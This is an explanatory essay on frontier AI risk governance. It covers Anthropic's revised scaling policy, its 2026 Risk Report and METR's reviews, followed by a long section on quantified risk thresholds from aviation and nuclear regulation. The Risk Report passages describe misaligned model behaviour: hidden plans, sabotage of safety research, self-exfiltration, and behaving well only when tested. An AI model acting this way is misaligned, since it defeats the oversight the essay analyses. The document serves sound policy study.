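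The argument holds if its premises are true, since a pause that hands the lead to a more reckless developer could make the world more dangerous. But every leading developer can make the same argument about the others, and if all of them do, nobody pauses, even if each would prefer that everyone did. The argument also depends on two assumptions that Anthropic has commercial reasons to believe: that rivals would not slow down in response, and that having Anthropic at the front reduces the danger more than its research adds to it by speeding up the race.

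### What took the promise's place

Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the industry, it recommends analysis and arguments "making a strong case for safety" instead of fixed lists of safeguards. The requirements differ most for AI that could replace Anthropic's own research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress. For such AI, Anthropic thinks a developer should make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. The argument must also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive.

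Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold consists of activities such as ambitious security research, keeping and analysing central records of AI development, and assessing how its models behave. Anthropic could complete all of them without being able to make the strong argument. It says it "cannot commit" to following its industry recommendations unilaterally, so it has not generally promised to meet the most demanding standard in its policy.

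An appendix sets out the exceptions, which apply once a model has crossed or is about to cross the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary.

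These promises apply only when Anthropic has a comfortable lead or when everyone in the race is careful. If the race is close and at least one competitor is careless, the company says only that it would strongly consider a pause. This third situation is the one its collective-action argument is about, and it is probably the most likely of the three.

Anthropic promises to say when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk, the danger it adds to that from other companies' models, is small. If Anthropic justifies going ahead in a high-risk industry partly on the grounds that its marginal risk is small, it must explain how its models compare with its rivals', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy ordinarily decide whether a risk assessment is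 adequate. When the marginal argument plays a major role, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in choosing directors, must both approve the report.

These rules make it harder for Anthropic to rely on a rising baseline without telling anyone. They don't stop the baseline from rising, because the policy sets no absolute level of risk at which the board and the trust would have to refuse. Anthropic also mainly reviews its own safety case, while an offshore operator submits its case to a regulator who can reject it. Anthropic itself writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers' arguments are adequate.

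Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July. Version 3.2 let the trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report, the company's periodic account of the dangers from its models. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, changed the threshold for automated research. If the overall pace of progress is steady or falling, Anthropic will not count the threshold as crossed just because progress would be much slower without AI tools.

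### Broken promises and Anthropic's replies

Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic answers that it always meant the policy to be a living document. That defends it against the charge of bad faith, but less well against the complaint about broken promises. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because it had promised to stop if necessary could have known that the wording might change without expecting the promise itself to be dropped. Anthropic also says it chose to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels, which means it removed the hardest requirements before they could constrain it.

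Zvi also claims that nothing in version 3 is a commitment, which goes too far. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, protecting staff who report violations, and paying for a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures. But these commitments are mostly about process, and he is right that the central standard, a "strong argument", requires readers to trust the company's judgement.

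In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed the policy change among several grievances against Anthropic. He also objected to the company's deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and its use of a weaker compliance document, which he said has no binding rules on models used inside the company. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who accepted that the company had handled some of these matters badly. According to Zvi's summary, Amodei defended the changes to the policy as necessary for flexibility.

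Amodei answered more broadly that Anthropic had made substantial sacrifices for safety in the same year. It had Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, after building stronger safeguards against hacking. He thinks the delay probably gave up a good part of a several-month lead. Anthropic's biology filters are so strict that biologists joke about them and competitors use them as a selling point for their own models. He also argued that a company at the frontier has far more power to raise the industry's standards.

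These are good reasons to think that Anthropic does more for safety than its policy requires. They don't fully answer Calvin's objection that nothing would require it to make a much larger sacrifice next time.

Calvin also objected to how much computing power Anthropic uses to speed up AI research. According to Zvi, Amodei called this ordinary business. Yet KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that Amodei had urged AI developers, in an essay of 12 September, to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The collective-action argument can reconcile these positions, since a company may want everyone to slow down without wanting to slow down alone. But that argument will persuade only people who accept that having Anthropic at the front makes the race less dangerous.

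### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August, the second under the new policy, is a good example of a safety claim made in words. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2, and addresses misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" previously. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

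In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi quotes Anthropic's definition of misalignment, which applies to computations inside the model. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the constitution Anthropic writes for its models. The definition therefore excludes honest mistakes but includes hidden plans, even if the output looks harmless.

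The other definitions divide misalignment into kinds:

- "Pervasive" misalignment occurs across a broad range of inputs, so it ought to show up in training or testing. "Context-dependent" misalignment occurs only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.
- "Known" misalignment is a kind that Anthropic has reason to think probably exists.
- "Severe" misalignment could contribute to one of eight routes to catastrophe, such as undermining safety research, planting weaknesses in code, or a model copying itself out of the company's control.

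None of the definitions that Zvi goes through is a scale of likelihood. Yet the argument has the form of a calculation. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk into three factors:

risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

It then estimates the factors in words. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and the company is "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. The expected harm is "low" for both known misalignment and unknown severe context-dependent misalignment.

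People use such words very differently. US intelligence agencies use "very unlikely" to mean between 5 and 20 per cent, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses it for anything from 0 to 10 per cent. Suppose two readers both take "somewhat likely" to mean that safeguards would fail 40 per cent of the time, but one thinks "very unlikely" means 10 per cent and the other thinks it means 0.1 per cent. Both could accept Anthropic's whole argument, yet the first would put the chance of unmitigated misalignment of this kind at 4 per cent and the second at 0.04 per cent.

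Multiplying the factors also works only if each probability takes the others into account. Zvi objects that undetected pervasive misalignment would mean Anthropic had been badly wrong about its own models, so its safeguards would probably have failed too. The share of harm that gets through would then be much higher than the safeguards' normal performance suggests.

A similar problem affects the evidence that such misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic gives four arguments, drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments in deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Each argument alone reaches only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four moderately strong arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but they may all fail together if they share a weakness, such as models that recognise tests and behave well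 in them. Anthropic's first claim is that models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and it accepts that many of its other claims would fail if that one did.

The overall rating also depends on whether the eight routes to catastrophe are the right ones to consider. Zvi thinks they are useful but insufficient, because they focus on intentional sabotage, while the failures behind OpenAI's Hugging Face breach did most of their damage as a side effect of models pursuing other goals.

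Together, Anthropic's claims would support a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because of increased uncertainty. This is a sensible precaution, much like treating a poorly studied system as less safe than a well-studied one with the same estimated risk. However, because "low" has no upper limit, readers cannot tell how much Anthropic allowed for error.

The verbal ratings do carry some information. Readers can see from a change from "very low" to "low" that the danger has grown, and the detailed reasoning gives critics specific claims to dispute. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic also retroactively worsened its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Zvi had expected little from these reports but now thinks they are valuable, because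 Anthropic revealed alarming facts that it did not have to disclose.

### What METR accepted and questioned

METR reviewed two parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. According to Zvi, the reviewers questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

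METR examined automated research in much more depth. The risk here is that AI systems will speed up AI development so much that every other danger arrives before anyone is ready for it. METR had already reviewed the same part of the February report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

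For the August report, Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL reports that METR also found that the public report "overall understates" how much AI development was accelerating.

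A reviewer can accept the rating and reject some of the evidence for it without contradiction. Models might speed up research a lot without yet being able to cause a catastrophe, and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. But "low" is also easy to agree with, because it can cover both the risk that Anthropic described and the somewhat larger one that METR's findings imply. Their agreement is therefore less informative than it would be if both had given a range.

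The threshold for dramatic acceleration is more precise. Anthropic would count it as crossed if AI capabilities advanced at twice the baseline rate, AI's contribution plausibly explained much of the increase, and the trend seemed likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if developers normally increase the effective scale of their systems ninefold in a year, they would have to increase it 81-fold.

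METR estimated that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who compared her colleagues' findings with the policy and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. The range includes values on both sides of the threshold, so someone could also reasonably conclude that Anthropic had not crossed it. Anthropic had complained in February that capability thresholds were ambiguous, and this numerical threshold has the same problem.

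Crossing the threshold would trigger Anthropic's promises about competitors. Anthropic would also have to get a full outside review of any Risk Report redacted so heavily that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions.

Heavy redaction already makes METR's work hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could state its main conclusions freely. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it.

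McCandlish accepted that the redactions make checking harder. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands relative to its policy.

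## What a quantified risk claim is and how one is made

A company that wanted to replace a rating such as "low" with a number would first have to decide what the number measured. A quantified risk claim states that a harm of a given size has at most a given probability over a given period, as long as certain mitigations are in place:

probability of a harm of at least size S in period T, given mitigations M ≤ p

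For example, a developer might claim that, with its present filters and account checks, there is at most a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its model will contribute to a cyberattack costing $1 billion or more. Without S, the claim could be about anything from a stolen password to a national blackout. Without T, nobody could tell whether 1 in 1,000 was the risk over a week or over a century. Even a risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to nearly 10 per cent over a decade. M matters because a claim that assumes working filters does not apply if a thief steals the model's weights.

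A risk tolerance can have the same form as a quantified risk claim, but it is a choice about how much risk to accept, while the claim is an estimate that new evidence can undermine. A developer could honestly estimate a yearly risk of 1 in 100, which would exceed a tolerance of 1 in 1,000. As with any safety claim, the developer has to show the evidence for its estimate.

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations have used such numbers for decades. Writers on AI often cite the regulators' figures, but sometimes in the wrong units.

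### One in a billion per flight hour

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the US aviation limit for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing as a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the same figure as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and calculates that it allows one such accident in every 114,155 years of flying.

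The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, is less strict than that. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) applies the figure to each "catastrophic failure condition", meaning a specific kind of system failure that would kill at least two people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. An airliner can have many of these, and if it had 100, each exactly at the limit, they would together cause one accident in 10 million flight hours, or about 1,140 years of continuous flying. The figure also leaves out accidents with other causes, such as a pilot's mistake in a fully working aircraft. The FAA warns that its numbers "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations".

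A binding FAA rule, amended by *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires manufacturers to design aircraft systems so that every catastrophic failure condition is "extremely improbable" and none results from a single failure. In its guidance, the FAA interprets "extremely improbable" as an average probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour. It can accept a calculated result up to three times higher, and manufacturers may propose other ways to show that they comply.

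British regulators derived the figure when they certified Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. Concorde's systems, they reasoned, should cause fewer than that. Adding up the probabilities of every possible hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

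(1 in 1,000,000) × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. Its numerical target, which is well known in safety engineering, comes from a rough accident rate, a rough percentage and a convenient round number. The target has lasted because, according to the FAA, aircraft that meet it and the accompanying design rules have proved acceptably safe in service.

To show compliance, a manufacturer lists what each system does, asks what would happen if it stopped or malfunctioned, and sorts the results by severity. For the worst ones, engineers can draw a fault tree, which works backwards from an event such as the loss of all steering to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. For example, an aircraft might need at least one of its two hydraulic systems, each of which fails once in 100,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, both systems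 will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, which is well within the limit. But if a bursting tyre could cut both systems' pipes once in 10 million hours, the failure rate is 100 times the limit. Engineers therefore spend much of their effort looking for common causes of failure.

The FAA does not rely on calculated probabilities alone. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough for the FAA to accept the design. When software is too complex to test in every possible state, manufacturers can rely on strict procedures for specifying and checking it. The FAA exempts emergency evacuation equipment from the probability requirement because too many factors affect an evacuation to calculate its probability. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

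Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain events. They want the same for AI. But developers train a model instead of designing it part by part, so they have little basis for guaranteeing that a particular failure cannot happen.

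### One in 10,000 and one in a million per year

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses two levels to judge the yearly risk that accidents at a nuclear site will kill a given person outside it, according to its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014). ONR treats a risk above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one below 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable, in which case inspectors do not normally press for improvements. Between the two levels, the operator has to show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Over 80 years, a person's chance of dying in such an accident would be about 1 in 125 at the upper level and about 1 in 12,500 at the lower level.

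Koessler and colleagues give these figures "per plant-year", which suggests that each plant has its own allowance. But ONR's levels cover all possible accidents at a site, so building a second reactor there does not double the permitted risk.

The figures come from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), the draft of a new edition, traces them to the Tolerability of Risk framework and a later guide, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The upper limit for workers is higher, at 1 in 1,000 a year for all the risks of their job.

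A limit on each person's risk does not distinguish between scattered deaths and a rare accident that kills many people at once, so ONR sets separate levels for the chance that accidents at a site kill 100 or more people. The upper level is 1 in 100,000 a year and the lower is 1 in 10 million a year. Analysts have to include deaths that very small doses of radiation would cause across the whole UK population over the following 100 years. These levels are probably the closest existing model for a limit on AI catastrophes, because they specify a size of harm, a period and a probability.

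An operator's licence requires it to produce a safety case showing compliance. For a complex plant, analysts estimate how often each kind of accident would happen, how much radiation would escape, and what dose would reach a hypothetical person nearby, allowing for wind and weather. ONR prefers best estimates to worst-case assumptions because the original framework drew on actual industrial data. If an existing plant exceeds the upper level, the operator can keep running it only by showing that no practicable improvement is available in the short term and that it has a plan to reduce the risk. Otherwise, ONR considers shutting it down.

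The levels guide inspectors and have no legal status of their own. In a consultation that opened in July, ONR (2026) proposed renaming its "targets" as "risk indicators" and the lower level as a "regulatory focus level", so that operators would not treat that level as a goal. ONR also plans to update the framework once a government panel reports on how much nuclear risk is tolerable. The final edition was due in December 2026, according to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

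| | US aviation | UK nuclear: individual | UK nuclear: major accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | A system failure that kills two or more people | Death of a given person outside the site | 100 or more deaths |
| Upper limit | About 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Unit | Per flight hour, for each failure condition | Per year, for all accidents at the site | Per year, for all accidents at the site |
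| Lower level | None | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |
| Status | Guidance on a binding rule | Guidance for inspectors | Guidance for inspectors |

The choice of unit would matter a great deal for AI. A limit per flight hour lets the number of accidents grow with traffic, while a limit per year does not. If a chatbot had a one-in-a-billion chance of contributing to a death in each conversation, and people held a billion conversations with it every day, it would contribute to about one death a day. A yearly limit suits a fast-growing service better, though the developer would have to make each conversation safer as use grew.

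### The size of a harm without its probability

AI policies often quantify the harm but not its probability. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

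These thresholds differ greatly. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people and caused little property damage could be catastrophic under SB 53, but it would fall short of xAI's figure and far short of OpenAI's.

None of the three definitions includes a probability. "Foreseeable and material" must exclude some remote possibilities, but a court could reasonably apply it to a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. The omission matters less in SB 53, which uses the definition mainly to settle which dangers a developer's published framework has to cover. A company deciding whether to release a model also needs a probability. ONR and xAI both use a figure of about 100 deaths, but only ONR adds how often such an accident may happen.

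Some companies put numbers on nearly every part of a risk threshold except the probability of harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects developers' thresholds for hacking, including one from Magic, a company that builds AI for programming. A model crosses Magic's threshold if it makes finding new software flaws at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker. Another of Magic's tests describes a malicious computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing power, who has "a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure". Magic gives no number for that chance.

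A risk limit can easily be stated as a number. Koessler and colleagues suggest a limit on marginal risk, meaning how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals will use it to cause a given amount of damage. Campos and colleagues give an example of a limit on absolute risk, "No more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That would allow about one such event a decade, which seems far too high, but at least people can see the number and object to it.

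### From a tolerance to measurable limits

Campos and colleagues adapt the methods of older industries to AI, starting with the risk tolerance. They think regulators should set it through a democratic process. Until that happens, they want each developer to state its own tolerance, consult the public and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. Koessler and colleagues add that whoever sets the tolerance has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of mitigations should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these.

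The tolerance applies to the total risk from all dangers, just as ONR's limits cover all the accidents at a site, so a developer can't use the full allowance separately for each danger. A developer that wants its model to be excellent at programming might allocate most of its permitted risk to cyberattacks and keep the model weak at biology.

The next task is to write scenarios that lead from a hazard to a harm. Besides fault trees, engineers use event trees, which follow an initial failure forwards through its possible results. An AI scenario might begin when a criminal group opens an account and end when a hospital loses access to its computers. Campos and colleagues also want insiders and outsiders to explore each model without a fixed list of dangers, to look for scenarios the analysts have missed. They give the example of a model that can read very long documents and can therefore learn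 something dangerous from material a user supplies, so removing that information from its training data is no longer enough.

Analysts then split each scenario into steps they can estimate, such as how many groups attempt an attack, how many use the model, and how often its safeguards fail. Touzet and colleagues stress that a model's test scores are inputs to this process, not its result. A score of 90 per cent on a hacking test affects only one or two of the steps, and it does not mean that anything outside the test has a 90 per cent chance of happening.

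Analysts can estimate some steps from tests, for example by paying experts to try to get past the safeguards. Incident reports help with others. Jackson and colleagues describe a case from early 2025, investigated by Anthropic, in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. The case shows that such attacks can work. To estimate how likely they are to work, an analyst would need to know how many similar criminals tried and failed, and failures are rarely reported.

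When nobody has measured a quantity, analysts ask experts to estimate it. In a Delphi survey, experts make estimates separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Campos and colleagues suggest using this method to find out which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. Developers could then build a test from those tasks, and passing it would correspond to that estimated increase in risk.

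Probabilistic risk assessment means estimating the likelihood and severity of each route to harm. It became prominent during the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor's core. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) advises assessors to use broad bands when data are scarce. For example, an assessor might conclude that an accident has a yearly probability of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 and would kill between 100 and 1,000 people. The expected harm would then be between 0.01 and 1 death a year. This hundredfold range is enough for a decision if all of it lies on the same side of the tolerance.

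Finally, after combining the steps, the analyst turns the result into limits that staff can check. A key risk indicator measures something that makes harm more likely, usually a model's ability. A key control indicator measures how well a mitigation works, such as how often attackers get past a filter. If the developer sets the tolerance and the value of one indicator, the risk model determines the value of the other.

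In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, must maintain a specified level of security to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent. If the developer cannot reach that level, it must pause development. This resembles the if-then commitments in existing safety frameworks. The large difference is that the risk tolerance determines how strong the safeguards must be, so the developer can't simply choose a convenient level.

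Risk estimates are still unreliable, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using them mainly to help set capability thresholds and making most decisions by those thresholds. Touzet and colleagues outline a more ambitious arrangement, in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with a set risk tolerance before approving a release.

### An invented example

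All the numbers in this example are invented. Criminals make ten serious attempts a year at a cyberattack that would cause at least $1 billion in damage. They try to use a certain model in 20 per cent of the attempts, and its safeguards fail in 5 per cent of those. When the safeguards fail, the model's help raises the attackers' chance of success by 1 percentage point. The model therefore adds:

10 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.001 attacks a year

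This is one extra billion-dollar attack every 1,000 years on average. At such a low rate, that is almost the same as a 1 in 1,000 chance of an extra attack each year.

If the tolerance is 0.0001 a year, or 1 in 10,000, the model exceeds it tenfold. To find out how good the safeguards need to be, the developer can divide the tolerance by the other three numbers:

0.0001 ÷ (10 × 0.20 × 0.01) = 0.005

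The safeguards must therefore fail in no more than 0.5 per cent of the attempts in which criminals use the model. This limit is the key control indicator. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the safeguards meet it would take about 600 realistic test attempts with no failures.

The developer could leave the safeguards alone and limit the model's ability instead. With a safeguard failure rate of 5 per cent, the model could raise the attackers' chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points. If experts judged that models generally give that much help once they score 30 per cent on a certain hacking test, a score of 30 per cent would be the key risk indicator, and a model that scored higher would need better safeguards.

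Everyone involved would have to agree on what counts as a failure. An attacker whose request is refused can rephrase it. If the safeguards fail on 0.5 per cent of requests and each attacker makes ten, about 5 per cent of attackers will get through, and the developer will have made no progress. A limit on failures per request would make it look as though the developer had met the tolerance when it hadn't.

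The number of attempts is also very uncertain. If it could be anywhere from 1 to 100 a year, the results change in proportion:

| Attempts a year | Added attacks a year, if safeguards fail in 5% of uses | Highest failure rate that meets the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.05% |

The existing safeguards are just good enough if there is one attempt a year, but they would have to be 100 times better if there were 100. The calculation doesn't show which row is right, but it shows that better data on the number of attempts could be more useful than another month of testing the model. Until it has that data, a careful developer would aim for 0.05 per cent, or publish the whole range and explain why it chose a less demanding figure.

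### Attempts with real evidence

Researchers have started to replace invented numbers with evidence, mostly for cyberattacks. The hardest number to estimate in the example is the 1 percentage point, because it depends on how a model's test score affects a criminal's chances. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray et al., 2025) is a pilot study of this problem. Experts received information from Cybench and gave probability estimates. Cybench's 40 exercises come from hacking competitions and list the fastest human team's time for each, which gave the experts some idea of what solving one implied. Murray and colleagues found the method promising but thought it needed improvement before anyone could rely on it.

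In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models for different kinds of attack, and split each attack into steps from a public catalogue of hackers' methods. They then estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The estimates came from a Delphi survey of human experts and from language models simulating experts. The language models are cheap to use but probably add little independent evidence, because they learned about hacking largely from what human experts have written.

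Barrett and colleagues combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value from the range for each step, calculates the resulting harm, and repeats the process many times. This produces a spread of possible outcomes instead of a single figure. The researchers found that AI generally made attacks faster and more effective and helped them reach more targets, although the reasons varied by type of attack.

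Their approach reveals a gap in the invented example, which assumes that the model changes only the attackers' chance of success. The model might also lead more people to attempt an attack. If 2 per cent of attempts normally succeed, one extra attempt a year would add an expected 0.02 successful attacks a year, 20 times the original estimate.

Jackson and colleagues use a different tool, the Bayesian network, which is a diagram of events and the probabilities that connect them. They apply it to phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. They consider how AI helps criminals write convincing messages, tailor them to the recipient and send more of them, and how it helps defenders. They turn these effects into measurable variables and use tests of models to supply some of the probabilities. They do not propose a single threshold, but they think thresholds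 should be quantitative so that people can tell when a model is approaching one.

A network is most useful when one factor affects several steps, as personalisation does in this invented example. A criminal sends 1,000 messages, and AI raises the number that are personalised from 100 to 600. Filters stop 60 per cent of the personalised messages and 90 per cent of the generic ones. Recipients click on 12 per cent of the personalised messages that get through and 3 per cent of the generic ones. Without AI, the criminal gets 7.5 clicks on average. With AI, 240 personalised and 40 generic messages get through and produce an average of 30 clicks.

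Across all 1,000 AI-assisted messages, the filters let 28 per cent through, and the average click rate would be 8.4 per cent if everyone received their message. Multiplying these averages gives about 23.5 clicks, which is more than a fifth too low because the messages most likely to get past the filters are also the ones people are most likely to click on. An analyst could make the same mistake in the billion-dollar example if the criminals who can defeat the safeguards are also the ones who would make the best use of the model.

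Analysts can also update one part of a network without rebuilding the rest. If new filters stopped 80 per cent of the personalised messages, the analyst would change only the filtering figure, and the estimate would fall from 30 clicks to about 16.

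## Do pledges without numbers constrain anyone?

A company that promises to develop AI safely does not have to do any of this estimating. Critics of such promises think that leaving out the number makes them close to worthless. Their argument has four steps:

1. A commitment constrains a company only if some decision that the company might realistically want to make would break it.
2. No identifiable decision breaks a promise to develop AI "safely" if the promise states no level of risk and the company judges its own compliance.
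3. Stating a maximum probability for a harm of a given severity would repair this.
4. General commitments without numbers therefore do little for governance.

Different critics hold different parts of this view, and SaferAI, a French nonprofit that assesses AI companies' risk management, comes closest to holding all of it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue that a developer with no stated risk tolerance still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but that outsiders then have trouble scrutinising that level. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that developers should have to show a regulator that each kind of risk is below a set limit. In *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, a member of a European standards group argues that advanced models should be "boundable", meaning,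 for example, that a developer can guarantee that a model's probability of failure won't exceed a certain level.

Other critics reach a similar conclusion without mentioning numbers. Lina Khan formerly chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. She dismissed the White House accord, saying that "self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, wants legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

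This difference matters because a promise to be safe can leave "safely" undefined and can also let the company judge whether it has kept the promise. These are separate faults. If correcting either one would be enough to constrain the company without a number, the critics who want numbers have misidentified the problem.

### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

A company that has stated how much risk it accepts would probably have done so in its safety framework. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practices in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. The criteria include whether the company looks for unknown dangers, how it tests its safeguards, and who can challenge its executives. A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion if it does not mention the subject, and 100 per cent if it meets the highest possible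 standard.

Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best rule any of them already had on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

No company stated a risk tolerance that combined a probability with a severity. OpenAI scored 10 per cent on this criterion because it quantified severe harm but not its probability. No company scored above 10 per cent for stating numerically how well its safeguards against misuse must work.

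Much of the wording also lets companies put off the decision. Under xAI's framework, the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk is "material and unjustifiable". If xAI kept a dangerous system running, it could argue that the risk was justifiable, or that it had only said "may". As the critics claim, it is hard to think of a realistic decision that would break this promise.

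The finding about tolerances deserves more weight than the percentages. SaferAI took its criteria from a risk management framework that three of the study's co-authors, Campos, Murray and Papadatos, helped write. A low score therefore partly means that a company does not manage risk the way SaferAI recommends. SaferAI also contributed to the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether the scores were generous.

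Stelling and colleagues also scored only the documents, so a company with careful staff and a thin document would score below one that wrote ambitious promises and ignored them. These limits hardly affect the finding about tolerances, since anyone can check the twelve documents for a probability. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks without adding one.

The critics still overstate their second step a little, because the word "safely" does rule out extremes. If a company released a model that its own staff expected to kill thousands of people, nobody would accept that it had developed the model safely. But the word doesn't settle the questions that companies actually face, such as whether to release a model after one month of testing or three.

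### A promise can be precise without a number

A promise is vague if people who know all the facts can still disagree about whether the company kept it, and unquantified if it states no level of risk. Many unquantified promises are clear, although critics often treat the two faults as the same. For example, the White House accord set no deadline for hiring an outside auditor, but Stan reports that the companies agreed at their meeting on 3 December 2026 to do so by 31 December. That promise states no level of risk, but anyone who knows the facts will be able to tell whether each company kept it.

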